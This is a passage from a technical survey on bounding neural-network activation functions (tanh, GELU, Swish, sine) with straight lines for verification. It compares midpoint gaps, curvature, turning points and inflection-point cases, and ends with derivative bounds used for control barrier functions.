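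The limit has another problem on wide intervals, where it keeps growing with w² while tanh levels off. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so two flat lines at those heights enclose it on any interval, and G cannot exceed 2. For any function that levels off, the difference between its largest and smallest values on the interval is also an upper limit on G, and it is tighter on wide intervals.

These large errors come from the formula, and the lines a verifier uses can be much closer to the curve. For tanh on [−2, 2], the upper line that starts at the left end of the curve and touches it on the right side equals 0.199 at the midpoint, and the matching lower line equals −0.199. A verifier can find such lines directly, without using M⁺ or M⁻.

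### Tighter quadratic bounds

The αBB limit assumes the largest curvature everywhere, even if the curve bends that strongly only at one point. Streeter and Dillon (2023), in *Sharp Taylor Polynomial Enclosures in One Dimension*, avoid this by measuring how far the function actually departs from its tangent. They enclose f between two parabolas that both touch it at a chosen point x₀:

f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + a(x − x₀)² ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + b(x − x₀)².

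The classical method sets a and b to half the smallest and half the largest value of f″ on the interval. The best possible a and b are instead the smallest and largest values of

(f(x) − f(x₀) − f′(x₀)(x − x₀)) / (x − x₀)²

for x in the interval. For the exponential function at x₀ = 0.5 on [0, 2], the classical method gives coefficients of 0.5 and 3.69. The sharp ones are about 0.70 and 1.45.

With x₀ at the midpoint, the two parabolas also limit G, because the upper envelope of f can't be higher than that of the upper parabola, and the lower envelope can't be lower than that of the lower parabola. This gives G ≤ w²·(b − a)/4, where a negative b or a positive a is replaced by zero. For tanh on [−2, 2], the sharp coefficients are about ±0.265, so the limit falls from 3.08 to 2.12, which is still more than five times the true gap.

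The improvement is much greater at a kink. The classical upper coefficient for the ReLU is infinite whenever the interval contains zero, so it gives no useful bound. On [−1, 3] with x₀ = 1, the sharp upper parabola is (x + 1)²/4, and the resulting limit on G is 1, compared with a true gap of 0.5.

Streeter and Dillon give closed formulas for the ReLU, leaky ReLU and softplus. The same formula covers GELU and Swish if the interval stays out of the regions far from zero where f″ stops falling. They prove that, as the interval shrinks, the distance between the sharp a and b becomes at most a third of the distance between the classical ones. G doesn't improve by this factor, because where f″ isn't zero, it approaches w²·|f″|/8 under both methods. They mainly intended their method for training neural networks, where a parabola that lies above the loss gives a safe step.

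### How quickly any relaxation can improve

Researchers in global optimisation compare relaxations by convergence order. A method has order γ if its largest error on an interval of width w is at most a constant times w^γ. In *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*, Kumar and Bajaj (2026) cite an earlier proof that two is the highest order in general for smooth nonlinear functions, and that both αBB and convex envelopes reach it. McCormick relaxations, which break a function into simple operations and bound each one, also have order two, according to *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017).

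Two methods with the same order can still differ greatly in tightness, because the order does not include the constant. A high order also guarantees little about tightness on wide intervals, such as the one in the first section's Swish example.

If f″ is nonzero at some point, the w²/8 law implies that on narrow intervals around it, every sound pair of straight lines is at least about w²·|f″|/8 apart at the midpoint. The convergence order of straight-line bounds therefore can't be higher than two. Better lines can remove any excess above this minimum, but only a narrower interval or a function with less curvature can lower the minimum.

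Curved bounds can be tighter than straight ones. A Taylor model, which combines a polynomial of degree q with a bound on the remaining error, can reach order q + 1 or higher. But finding the lowest value of a general polynomial over a box is NP-hard, and back-substitution needs straight-line bounds.

Kumar and Bajaj propose a way around the first difficulty. They subtract from the second-order Taylor polynomial a cubic term large enough to cover the error, which gives a sound lower bound of order three. To save computation, they look for its minimum only at the corners of the box, which works if the bound is concave along every axis. Their condition for concavity is not sufficient. For y² on [−1, 1], it allows the lower bound y² − 0.1·|y|³, which is 0.9 at both corners, so the method would give 0.9 as a lower bound on y² even though y² is 0 in the middle. They report that the method needed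 fewer boxes and less time than αBB on 130 test problems, but those results can't be relied on until the condition is corrected.

### Curvature of the whole network

So far, curvature has meant the bending of one activation function as its pre-activation changes. Some methods instead bound the bending of the whole network as its input changes. The two are related, but the network's curvature also depends on its weights.

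In a network with one input x, one neuron and the output a·σ(kx), where σ is now any smooth activation function, the second derivative of the output is a·k²·σ″(kx). Multiplying the input weight k by 10 makes the network bend up to 100 times as sharply, without changing σ. It also loosens a linear relaxation, because it widens the pre-activation interval. If x has a range of width r, that interval has width |k|·r, and the neuron's gap is k²r²·|σ″(ξ)|/8 if σ bends only one way on the interval.

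*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses network curvature to prove robustness without bounding the activation function with lines. The method bounds the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's, over all inputs. These bounds limit how quickly the difference can bend towards zero, and they turn the search for the nearest misclassified input into a convex optimisation problem whose solution gives a safe distance. If the two scores are equal at the solution, it is the true nearest point and the safe distance can't be improved. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, this happened for 44% of inputs to a two-layer network and 20% of inputs to a four-layer one.

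Without special training, the curvature bounds can be so large that the safe distances are tiny, especially for deep networks. Penalising the bound during training gave a two-layer network a certified accuracy of 69.79% on MNIST, compared with 44.96% for a network trained with interval bounds. With four layers, the figures were 53.19% and 44.66%. On networks trained with the penalty, the curvature method's certificates were also significantly larger than CROWN's, but this comparison favours the curvature method because the penalty reduces the curvature bounds that the method relies on.

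Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, later tightened the curvature bound by building it up layer by layer, and replaced the optimisation with a formula. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by a margin m, the gradient of that margin has size g, and the gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The safe distance is then

(√(g² + 2Lm) − g) / L.

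With m = g = 1, this is 0.73 for L = 1 and 0.36 for L = 10. As L approaches zero, it approaches 1, the exact answer for a straight-line function. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the six-layer fully connected network had an accuracy of 62.1%, and 52.09% of the test images were certified against changes of up to 36/255 in Euclidean length. An ordinarily trained version was about as accurate but had a certified accuracy of zero.

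These methods need a slope that changes gradually, so they do not apply directly to ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but its slope can jump where the pieces meet. Entesari and colleagues can handle the ELU, which is z for positive inputs z and an exponential curve for negative ones. The slope of the standard ELU does not jump at zero, although its second derivative does.

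## Turning points: whether non-monotone functions are harder to bound

A function is monotone if it never changes between rising and falling. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus are monotone, but GELU, Swish and Mish each fall slightly over the more negative inputs, turn once, and then rise. Contrary to a common claim, this turn does not make them harder to enclose between two straight lines, because adding a straight line to a function can create or remove a turning point but never changes the midpoint gap G. Parts of the argument for that claim are true, however, and they matter for cruder bounds that use constants instead of sloping lines.

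### The argument, premise by premise

1. On any interval, a monotone function has its largest and smallest values at the two ends. A function that turns may have one of them inside.
2. A rule that checks only the ends can therefore be unsound for a function that turns.
3. A function that turns has to bend.
4. Bending opens a gap between the best upper and lower lines.
5. So non-monotone functions have looser linear relaxations than monotone ones.

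The first four statements are true, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. An unsound rule needs repair, but the repaired rule may be just as tight. Statements 3 and 4 show only that a function with a turning point has some gap. Monotone functions can have a gap too, because they also bend, and some bend more than functions with turning points do.

*Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It uses a bounding method that takes little computation but works only for monotone activations, and notes that the alternatives for non-monotone ones might require a lot of computation. This doesn't establish how tight the alternatives are.

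### Constant bounds need the turning points

Interval bound propagation takes little computation. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes it as a special case of linear relaxation in which the bounds are boxes, which means that the lines bounding the activation function from above and below are both flat.

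A linear layer with weights W and constants b maps a box with centre μ and half-widths r to a box with centre Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function h then maps each coordinate's interval [l, u] to [h(l), h(u)]. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) assumes a monotone activation so that applying the function to the two endpoints gives a valid output interval.

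The end-point rule can fail badly for LiSHT, z·tanh z. On [−1, 1] the function equals 0.762 at both ends, so the rule gives an interval of zero width, although the function drops to 0 in the middle. For GELU the error is smaller, but the bounds are still unsound. On [−2, 0] the end values are −0.046 and 0, while the function falls to −0.170 at its turning point, z = −0.752. A verifier using the rule could therefore wrongly conclude that the neuron's output never falls below −0.1.

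A non-monotone function can be bounded by checking its turning points as well as the end points of the input interval. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) assumes monotone activations for convenience, but notes that its method extends to functions with a bounded number of local maxima and minima. The function is monotone between neighbouring turning points, so the end-point rule applies to each piece, and the lowest and highest values over all pieces are the bounds.

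*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021) covers functions that fall to a global minimum, rise to a global maximum, and then fall again, where either extreme may lie at infinity. Most activation functions fit this pattern, including GELU, Mish, Swish and the monotone functions. The lower bound is the global minimum if its location is inside the interval, and otherwise the smaller end value. The upper bound works the same way with the maximum. For Swish, the user has to supply one extra number, the location of its minimum. The resulting constant bounds are exact, so a single turning point adds almost no difficulty here.

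*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) rewrites each non-monotone layer in an equivalent non-decreasing form, which doubles the number of activation variables in that layer. One way to do this is to track a function's total rise and total fall separately, then subtract the fall from the rise. For Swish on [−2, 2], the rise lies between 0 and 2.040 and the fall between 0.238 and 0.278. Subtracting the smallest fall from the largest rise gives an upper bound of 1.802, slightly above the true maximum of 1.762, because the two occur at different values of z.

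### The same gap with and without a turning point

The function arctan²z falls until zero and rises afterwards, while AtanSq, which is arctan²z − z, falls everywhere. The two differ only by the linear term z, so they have the same G on every interval.

On [−1, 1], arctan²z equals 0.617 at both ends and 0 at the midpoint. Its upper envelope is flat at 0.617 and its lower envelope touches 0 at the midpoint, so G is 0.617. AtanSq subtracts z from both envelopes, so the gap between them is still 0.617. The best lines are 0.617 − z and −z.

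With constant bounds, by contrast, the monotone function of the pair has the looser bounds. Arctan²z stays between 0 and 0.617, so its constant bounds are 0.617 apart. AtanSq falls from 1.617 to −0.383, so its constant bounds are 2.0 apart, more than three times as far. Flat lines can't follow a slope, so they must span the function's whole range, and a function that rises or falls all the way across an interval usually covers a larger range than one that turns back.

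This difference also affects the bounds on a network's output. Suppose an output is y = f(z) + z, where f is AtanSq and z lies in [−1, 1], so y = arctan²z. Adding the constant bounds on f to the range of z gives y a range of −1.383 to 2.617. With the sloping lines, back-substitution cancels z and gives the exact range, 0 to 0.617.

Adding a suitable multiple of z makes every common non-monotone activation function rise everywhere, because each has a limit on how steeply it falls. GELU's slope is never below −0.129, so GELU(z) + 0.13z rises everywhere. Swish's slope is never below −0.0999, so Swish(z) + 0.1z does too. These additions remove the turning points but leave G unchanged, so turning points do not cause loose lines.

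Some line-drawing rules fail on GELU, including the DeepPoly rule for S-shaped functions, which relies on the slope being smallest at one end of the interval. GELU's slope is smallest at the inflection point at z = −1.414. On an interval that starts below zero, the rule draws the lower line from the left end of the curve with the smaller of the two end slopes. For GELU on [−2, 0], that line is at −0.152 when z = −0.752, above the curve's −0.170, so it is unsound. The turning point is not the cause, because the rule's line for the monotone function GELU(z) + 0.13z crosses the curve by the same amount.

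### ReLU, GELU and Swish side by side

The ReLU is itself a tilted copy of a function that turns:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives the linear bounds for the ReLU and the absolute value side by side, and they have the same structure. Because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, halving the lines that bound |z| and adding z/2 gives lines that bound the ReLU. A lower line for |z| can have any slope from −1 to 1, which becomes a slope from 0 to 1 for the ReLU.

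The ReLU's gap is therefore half that of |z| on every interval. This difference comes from the jump in slope at zero, which is 1 for the ReLU and 2 for |z|. The function |z|/2 also turns at zero, but its slope jumps by 1 and its gap equals the ReLU's. The larger gap of |z| is thus not evidence that non-monotone functions are harder to bound.

GELU splits in the same way, and so does Swish, by the identity given earlier:

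GELU(z) = z/2 + z·(Φ(z) − ½)

Swish(z) = z/2 + LiSHT(z/2).

In all three identities, the second term is symmetric about zero, has its minimum there, and grows with distance from zero. On an interval [−h, h], its upper envelope at the midpoint is therefore its value at h, and its lower envelope is 0. This gives

- G = h/2 for the ReLU,
- G = h·(Φ(h) − ½) for GELU,
- G = (h/2)·tanh(h/2) for Swish.

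GELU and Swish have smaller gaps than the ReLU on every interval centred on zero, because Φ(h) − ½ is below ½ and tanh is below 1. The table gives values for h = 2, with five other functions for comparison.

| Function on [−2, 2] | Turning point inside | Midpoint gap G | Distance between constant bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanh | none | 0.398 | 1.928 |
| Softplus | none | 0.434 | 2.000 |
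| Swish | −1.278 | 0.762 | 2.040 |
| Mish | −1.192 | 0.846 | 2.253 |
| GELU | −0.752 | 0.954 | 2.124 |
| ReLU | none | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| AtanSq | none | 1.226 | 4.000 |
| LiSHT | 0 | 1.928 | 1.928 |

When the functions are ranked by gap, monotone and non-monotone ones are mixed throughout. Three functions with a turning point have a smaller gap than the ReLU, while AtanSq, which is monotone, has a larger gap than the ReLU. LiSHT has the largest gap in the table and is the only function there for which sloping lines give no tighter bounds than constants. Constant bounds are exactly as wide for tanh as for LiSHT, but tanh's gap is about a fifth as large because most of its range comes from a steady rise that sloping lines can follow.

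The order can change on intervals that are not centred on zero, as the previous section showed for GELU and the ReLU, but even there the turning point is a poor guide to the size of the gap. G is 0.054 on the interval of width 1 centred on GELU's turning point, and 0.096 on [−0.5, 0.5], where GELU rises throughout. GELU bends almost twice as sharply at zero as at its turning point, and the gaps differ by nearly the same factor. On the interval around the turning point, GELU is looser than the ReLU, whose gap there is zero. Softplus is also looser than the ReLU on that interval, with a gap of about 0.027, although it has no turning point.

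A verifier can bound GELU without using its turning point. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper and a lower line for GELU on intervals that contain zero. The upper line is the chord, as for the ReLU. The lower line is a tangent, and its point of contact can lie anywhere between those of two other tangents, one passing through the left end of the curve and one through the right end. The verifier can adjust the point of contact within this range to improve the bound on the network.

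The chord is always a sound upper bound on these intervals because GELU is z multiplied by an increasing function, Φ(z). For z between 0 and u, z·Φ(z) is at most z·Φ(u), so the curve lies on or below the segment from the origin to its right end. For z between l and 0, the curve likewise lies on or below the segment from its left end to the origin. The chord passes above the origin, so it lies on or above both segments. The same argument covers Swish, Mish and LiSHT, which have the same form.

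### How much gap a turn guarantees

Statement 3 can be made exact. Suppose that somewhere inside the interval the function dips a distance d below the lower of its two end values. The chord never goes below that end value, so the envelopes are at least d apart at the bottom of the dip. Their distance at the midpoint is at least half of their greatest distance, as an earlier section showed, and therefore

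G ≥ d/2.

The same holds for a hump that rises d above the higher end value.

This guarantee is weak for the usual activation functions because their dips are shallow. On [−2, 2], GELU dips 0.124 below its left end, so the guaranteed gap is only 0.062, less than a tenth of the actual 0.954. Swish dips by 0.040 on the same interval, which guarantees 0.020 out of 0.762. For arctan²z on [−1, 1], the dip is 0.617 and the guarantee is half of the true gap. A deep dip therefore implies loose lines, but a monotone function can also have a gap close to its whole range. For example, tanh on [−100, 100] has a gap of 1.88, close to its limit of 2.

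### Many turning points: the sine

Some networks use the sine as an activation function, for instance to represent images and scenes. The sine has infinitely many turning points, so if turning points alone made a function harder to bound, the effect should be clearest here.

| Interval for sin z | Width | Turning points inside | Midpoint gap G | Distance between constant bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
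| [−π/2, π/2] | π | 0 | 0.28 | 2 |
| [−π/4, 3π/4] | π | 1 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| [0, π] | π | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [0, 2π] | 2π | 2 | 1.36 | 2 |
| [π/2, 5π/2] | 2π | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| [0, 4π] | 4π | 4 | 2 | 2 |

On [0, π] the sine is a single arch. The upper envelope is the curve itself, which is 1 at the midpoint, and the lower envelope is the chord at height 0, so G is 1. On [0, 2π] the arch is followed by a trough. The upper envelope follows the curve until about z = 1.79, then runs straight to the right end, and its height at the midpoint is 0.68. The lower envelope's height there is −0.68, so G is about 1.36.

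On [0, 4π] the upper envelope is flat at height 1 between the peaks at π/2 and 5π/2, and the lower envelope is flat at −1 between the troughs at 3π/2 and 7π/2. The midpoint, 2π, lies in both flat stretches, so G is 2 and the best straight lines are the constants 1 and −1. The same is true of every interval at least 4π wide, because each half contains both a peak and a trough. An interval with 40 turning points therefore has the same G as one with four, although the enclosed area w·G grows with the width.

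Unlike the sine's gap, the ReLU's can grow without limit as the interval widens. Neither function is ever steeper than 1, but on [−2π, 2π] the sine turns four times and has a gap of 2, while the ReLU has a gap of π, about 3.14.

The gap depends as much on where the interval lies as on its width. The first three intervals in the table are all π wide, but the gap rises from 0.28 to 1 as the centre moves from an inflection point to a peak. Curvature widens the gap most in the middle of the interval. It is strongest there when the centre is a peak and zero when the centre is an inflection point, where the function also bends in opposite directions on either side. Placement also affects the gap in the two intervals of width 2π, but here the interval with fewer turning points has the larger gap. [π/2, 5π/2] contains one turning point and has a gap of 2, while [0, 2π] contains two and has a gap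 of 1.36.

The tightest row is the only one without a turning point inside its interval, which could support the claim. The function z + sin z separates the two explanations. Its slope, 1 + cos z, is never negative, so it has no turning points. It differs from the sine by a straight line, so all six gaps are the same as the sine's, from 0.28 on [−π/2, π/2] to 2 on [0, 4π]. Its constant bounds on [0, 4π] are 4π apart, about 12.6, compared with 2 for the sine.

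Many turning points complicate the rule for drawing lines. Shi and colleagues use the chord for each side where it is sound. Where it isn't, they treat the sine as an S-shaped function if it is monotone on the interval with at most one inflection point, as on [−1.5, 1.5]. Otherwise, they shift each end of the interval by a multiple of 2π into a standard cycle and find the limiting tangents by binary search. The lower line can then move continuously from a tangent near the left end to one near the right end. Halfway through, it is flat at −1 and touches several troughs at once, so the point of contact can jump from one trough to another while the line stays still.

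Kern and colleagues show that the number of peaks hardly affects the computation. To place an upper line of slope m, they need the largest value of sin z − mz on the interval. This expression has one local maximum in each period, and its height changes by −2πm from each period to the next. Only the first of these maxima can be the largest if m is positive, and only the last if m is negative. The verifier therefore has to check only that point and the two ends of the interval, however many periods the interval contains. If m is zero, all the peaks have height 1, and the line is the constant upper bound.

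### Where the looseness comes from in practice

Non-monotone functions have often had loose lines in practice, which may explain why the claim seems plausible. Many of these functions are new, and tools often bound them by breaking them into simpler parts, as in the first section's Swish example. But Paulsen and Wang also report much tighter lines for LogLog, which has no turning point, when it is handled as a whole rather than in parts.

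Hand-written rules can also be loose for familiar monotone functions. In one example from Kern and colleagues, α-CROWN's initial lines for tanh enclose an area of 7.48, while their own lines for the same interval enclose 4.54. Both pairs are sound, and the difference in area comes entirely from the rule used to choose the lines.

Their verification counts aren't consistently related to monotonicity either. On the MNIST networks, the two monotone functions, AtanSq and LogLog, had the lowest counts of the six functions tested, but on CIFAR-10 LogLog had the highest. Each function was tested in a separately trained network, so these counts also depend on the weights and the widths of the pre-activation intervals.

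## Inflection points: why S-shaped curves and GELU need several cases

A smooth curve that bends only one way needs a single rule. If it bends upward, the chord between its end points is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line; if it bends downward, the two swap. When the pre-activation interval contains an inflection point, either line may cross the curve. The rules for tanh, the sigmoid and GELU therefore have several cases, and the verifier has to check which lines are still sound.

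### Where the simple rule fails

If a function is convex over a whole interval, its chord is an upper bound there and any of its tangents is a lower bound. Tanh on [−2, 2] is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, and neither its chord nor its tangent at the midpoint is a lower or an upper bound. The chord passes through the origin with slope 0.482, so at z = 1 it is at 0.482, below the curve's 0.762, and at z = −1 it is above the curve by the same amount. The tangent at the midpoint is y = z, which is above tanh for positive z and below it for negative z.

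A chord can still be a sound upper line when the interval contains an inflection point. On [−2, 0.5], tanh changes from convex to concave at zero, yet it stays on or below its chord. The chord has a slope of 0.570 and the curve has a slope of 0.786 at the right end, so the curve approaches the shared end point from below. For any curve that is convex first and concave afterwards, comparing these two slopes is enough to determine whether the chord is a sound upper line on the whole interval.

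### The three cases for tanh and the sigmoid

Tanh and the sigmoid are both convex for negative z and concave for positive z, so the position of the interval gives three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex. The chord goes above and the tangent at the midpoint goes below.
- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave. The tangent at the midpoint goes above and the chord goes below.
- If l < 0 < u, the interval contains the inflection point, and the verifier has to choose each line separately.

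For the upper line on a mixed interval, imagine a ruler fixed at the left end of the curve and lowered until it rests on the concave part. It touches the curve at a point t where

f′(t) = (f(t) − f(l)) / (t − l).

This line is an endpoint tangent. It is sound on the concave part because it is tangent to the curve there. On the convex part, it meets the curve at l and lies above it at the inflection point. A convex curve can't rise above a line that is on or above it at both ends, so the line is sound there too.

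If t lies inside the interval, the upper envelope follows the endpoint tangent from l to t and then follows the curve. If t lies at or beyond u, the envelope is the chord. The line with the least area meets the envelope at the midpoint c, so the best upper line is

- the chord if t ≥ u,
- the endpoint tangent if c ≤ t < u,
- the tangent at the midpoint if t < c.

For tanh with l = −2, t is about 0.77 for any u. The chord is therefore the best upper line for u up to 0.77, and the endpoint tangent is best from there to u = 3.54. For larger u, the midpoint is to the right of 0.77, so the midpoint tangent is sound and encloses less area. The lower line follows the same rule with left and right exchanged, so its endpoint tangent starts at the right end of the curve and touches the convex part.

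### Tanh on [−2, 2] in full

The left end of the curve is at (−2, −0.964). The slope of tanh at t is 1 − tanh²t, so the point of contact solves

(1 − tanh²t)·(t + 2) = tanh t + 0.964.

No simple formula gives t, but bisection finds it quickly. The left side minus the right side is 0.540 at t = 0.5 and −0.466 at t = 1, so the solution lies between them. At t = 0.75 the difference is 0.041, so the solution lies between 0.75 and 1. Further bisection gives t ≈ 0.770. This is the only positive solution because the difference falls steadily for positive t.

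The slope there is 0.582. Starting from −0.964, the line climbs 2 · 0.582 by the midpoint, where its height is 0.199. Tanh is symmetric about the origin, so the lower line has the same slope and a height of −0.199 at the midpoint. The two lines are

0.582z + 0.199 and 0.582z − 0.199.

The midpoint gap G is therefore 0.398, and the least area is 4 · 0.398 ≈ 1.59. Because the lines are parallel, they also bound the thinnest strip that contains the curve.

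When the bisection stops, the verifier should use the right end of the remaining range as the point of contact. Every tangent that touches the curve between 0.770 and 2 is a sound upper line, but one that touches slightly to the left of 0.770 is not. For example, the tangent at 0.75 has a height of −1.005 at z = −2, which is below the curve's −0.964. The tangent at 0.8 is sound and only slightly looser than the one at 0.770, with a height of 0.217 at the midpoint.

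The sigmoid needs no separate calculation, because σ(z) = ½ + ½·tanh(z/2). Its lines on [−4, 4] come from those of tanh on [−2, 2]. The upper line touches the curve at 1.54 and has slope 0.145. G is 0.199, half its value for tanh.

DeepPoly avoids the search by drawing the lower line from the left end and the upper line from the right end. Both lines use the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. For tanh on [−2, 2] that slope is 0.071, and the lines are 1.65 apart at the midpoint, about four times the minimum.

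CROWN uses different lines for these functions. Shi and colleagues list results for CROWN and DeepPoly on eight MNIST networks, with 100 test images each. CROWN verified more images on all four sigmoid networks, for instance 53 against 30 on a network with six layers of 100 neurons. On the four tanh networks, DeepPoly verified more images on two (38 against 18 and 39 against 24) and CROWN verified more on the other two (44 against 18 and 55 against 16). The DeepPoly counts come from an earlier paper with the same settings, so differences between the two programs may also have affected the results. Even so, a larger enclosed area did not always mean fewer verified images. DeepPoly's lines meet the curve at the ends of the interval, which also helped the end-point tangents in the earlier example with two sigmoid neurons.

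### The six cases for GELU

GELU has inflection points at −√2 and √2. It is convex between them and concave on either side. The endpoints of the interval can fall into these three regions in six ways.

| Position of l and u | Shape on [l, u] | Upper line | Lower line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both below −√2 | concave | tangent | chord |
| l below −√2, u in the middle | concave, then convex | chord, or tangent touching left of −√2 | chord, or tangent touching right of −√2 |
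| Both in the middle | convex | chord | tangent |
| l in the middle, u above √2 | convex, then concave | chord, or tangent touching right of √2 | chord, or tangent touching left of √2 |
| Both above √2 | concave | tangent | chord |
| l below −√2, u above √2 | concave, convex, concave | chord | tangent touching in the middle |

Symmetry removes some of this work because GELU(−z) equals GELU(z) − z. Reflecting the interval about zero therefore changes the function only by a straight line and leaves G the same. For example, the lines for [−2.5, −0.5] follow from those for [0.5, 2.5].

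In the last row, the tangents drawn from the two endpoints limit the lower line. On [−2, 2], the tangent from the left endpoint touches the curve at about −1.18, and the one from the right endpoint touches it at about 1.18. Any tangent that touches the curve between these two points is a sound lower line, with a slope between −0.116 and 1.116. The tangent at zero encloses the least area with the chord, and the gap between them is the 0.954 from the previous section.

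Shi and colleagues group intervals by their position relative to zero instead of the inflection points. An interval entirely on one side of zero contains at most one inflection point, so they treat GELU there like an S-shaped function. On an interval that contains zero, they use the upper chord and adjustable lower tangent from the previous section, which needs fewer cases than the table.

### A refined relaxation for GELU

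In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on these lines for networks that run on encrypted data. Such a network has to replace each activation function with a polynomial that is accurate on a chosen interval but quickly diverges from the function outside it. When they chose the intervals from sample data, small changes to the images pushed values outside the intervals on 46.7% of test images for one CIFAR-10 network. Intervals from a verifier prevent this, but wide intervals make the polynomials less accurate, so tight bounds are valuable.

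Their relaxation has three adjustable tangent points. One is for the lower line, and the other two are for upper lines that touch GELU's left and right concave stretches. The verifier first checks whether the chord over the input interval is a sound upper or lower bound. If it is a sound upper bound, the verifier uses it as the upper line and a tangent as the lower line. If it is a sound lower bound, the verifier uses it as the lower line and a tangent as the upper line. If it is neither, both lines are tangents. For each tangent, the verifier finds the range of contact points that give a sound bound. When the chord is a sound upper bound, it finds the range for the lower tangent with the binary search of Shi and colleagues.

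Each contact point starts at the midpoint of the interval. If the tangent there is not sound, the verifier moves the point to the nearest end of the sound range. This choice minimizes the area for the same reason the tanh rule does.

Kern, Manino and colleagues found that these lines were significantly tighter than those of Shi and colleagues at the start of the calculation, but that the difference was minimal after the verifier had adjusted the contact points to improve the network's bounds. They give no figures for either comparison. Both methods probably end up searching almost the same set of sound lines, so a better starting point mostly saves work. The refinement should therefore matter most when the verifier skips the adjustment or can run it only briefly.

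The time needed to find the lines also matters. In one software implementation, GELU's lines took significantly longer to compute than ReLU's.

### Where the inflection point lies

An inflection point near one end of the interval often has little effect on the rule or the gap, but one near the middle can require a different pair of lines. The table shows intervals of width 2 at successive positions along GELU, moving past the inflection point at √2 ≈ 1.414.

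| Interval | Inflection point | Upper line | Lower line | Midpoint gap G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1.5, 3.5] | outside | midpoint tangent | chord | 0.035 |
| [1.2, 3.2] | near the left end | midpoint tangent | chord | 0.040 |
| [0.5, 2.5] | near the midpoint | tangent from the left end | tangent from the right end | 0.030 |
| [0, 2] | in the right half | chord | midpoint tangent | 0.136 |
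| [−1, 1] | outside | chord | midpoint tangent | 0.341 |

On [1.2, 3.2], GELU is convex for the first tenth of the interval, but the rule for concave functions still gives the best lines. On [0, 2], it is concave for more than a quarter of the interval, but the rule for convex functions still works. Of these five intervals, only [0.5, 2.5] needs endpoint tangents.

That interval needs the most complicated rule but has the smallest gap of the five. As with the sine, the gap is small when an inflection point lies near the middle of the interval. On [−1, 1], where a single chord and tangent are enough, the gap is more than ten times as large because GELU bends most sharply near zero.

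### How the number of cases grows

A function with k inflection points has k + 1 stretches, each of which bends only one way. The left end of the interval can lie in any of them, and the right end in the same one or any later one, which gives

(k + 1)(k + 2)/2

cases. This is 1 for softplus, 3 for tanh, 6 for GELU, Swish and Mish, and 10 for a function with three inflection points. The formula counts only the positions of the end points. On a mixed interval, the verifier also has to decide whether each line is a chord, an endpoint tangent or a tangent at the midpoint.

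Special structure in a function, such as GELU's symmetry, can reduce the number of cases. Without it, somebody has to derive and check every case by hand for each new function. A mistake can make the verifier unsound, and an overly cautious rule makes its bounds loose. General methods avoid the list of cases by choosing a slope and calculating how high a line with that slope has to be to bound the function.

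### Bounds on the derivative

Some properties depend on a network's gradient, so the verifier also has to enclose the derivative of the activation function. One example is a control barrier function, which engineers use to prove that a controller can keep a system such as a robot in a safe set of states. This function, B, must be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is zero or more, some available control action must also satisfy

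(rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. B can then fall towards zero but can't go below it, so the system stays safe. The rate of change of B is its gradient times the velocity of the system's state.

If B is a neural network, then by the chain rule its gradient is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor contains the layer's weights and the derivatives f′ of its activation functions at their pre-activations. A verifier can enclose f′ between two lines, as it does f, but f′ has its own inflection points.

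The derivative of the sigmoid, σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 0.25 at zero and inflection points at ±ln(2 + √3), or about ±1.32. It is concave between the inflection points and convex on either side, so it needs the same six cases as GELU with the upper and lower bounds swapped.

The gap depends strongly on where the interval lies. On [−2, 2] the best lines are flat, at 0.25 and 0.105, and G is 0.145. The interval [0, 4] is just as wide, but the bell curve decreases across it, so sloping lines can follow it more closely. The upper line passes through the curve's right endpoint and is tangent to it at 0.55, while the lower line passes through the left endpoint and is tangent at 2.18. Their heights at the midpoint are 0.142 and 0.104, so G is only 0.038, compared with a gap of 0.232 for constant bounds on the same interval.

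An activation function's derivative can have more inflection points than the function itself. Tanh has one, but its derivative has two, at about ±0.66. GELU has two, but its derivative has three, at −2, 0 and 2, which raises the number of cases from six to ten.

Constant bounds on f′ are simpler. The derivative rises where f is convex and falls where f is concave, so it changes direction only at the inflection points of f. A verifier can therefore find the range of f′ by evaluating it at the ends of the interval and at any inflection points inside. Kern, Manino and colleagues use this rule for GELU. On [−1, 2], GELU's derivative is −0.083 at the left end and 1.085 at the right, but it peaks at 1.129 at the inflection point √2, so checking only the ends would give an upper bound that is too low.

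They use the range to compare the original network with its polynomial copy. If a GELU neuron's pre-activation increases by 0.1 within [−1, 2], its output changes by between −0.083 · 0.1 and 1.129 · 0.1. On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, they proved that the two versions' outputs never differ by more than 0.0003. For a ReLU network of the same size, the proven limit was 2.93. Much of this difference arises because polynomials fit a smooth curve far better than one with a kink.

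### From derivatives to control barrier functions

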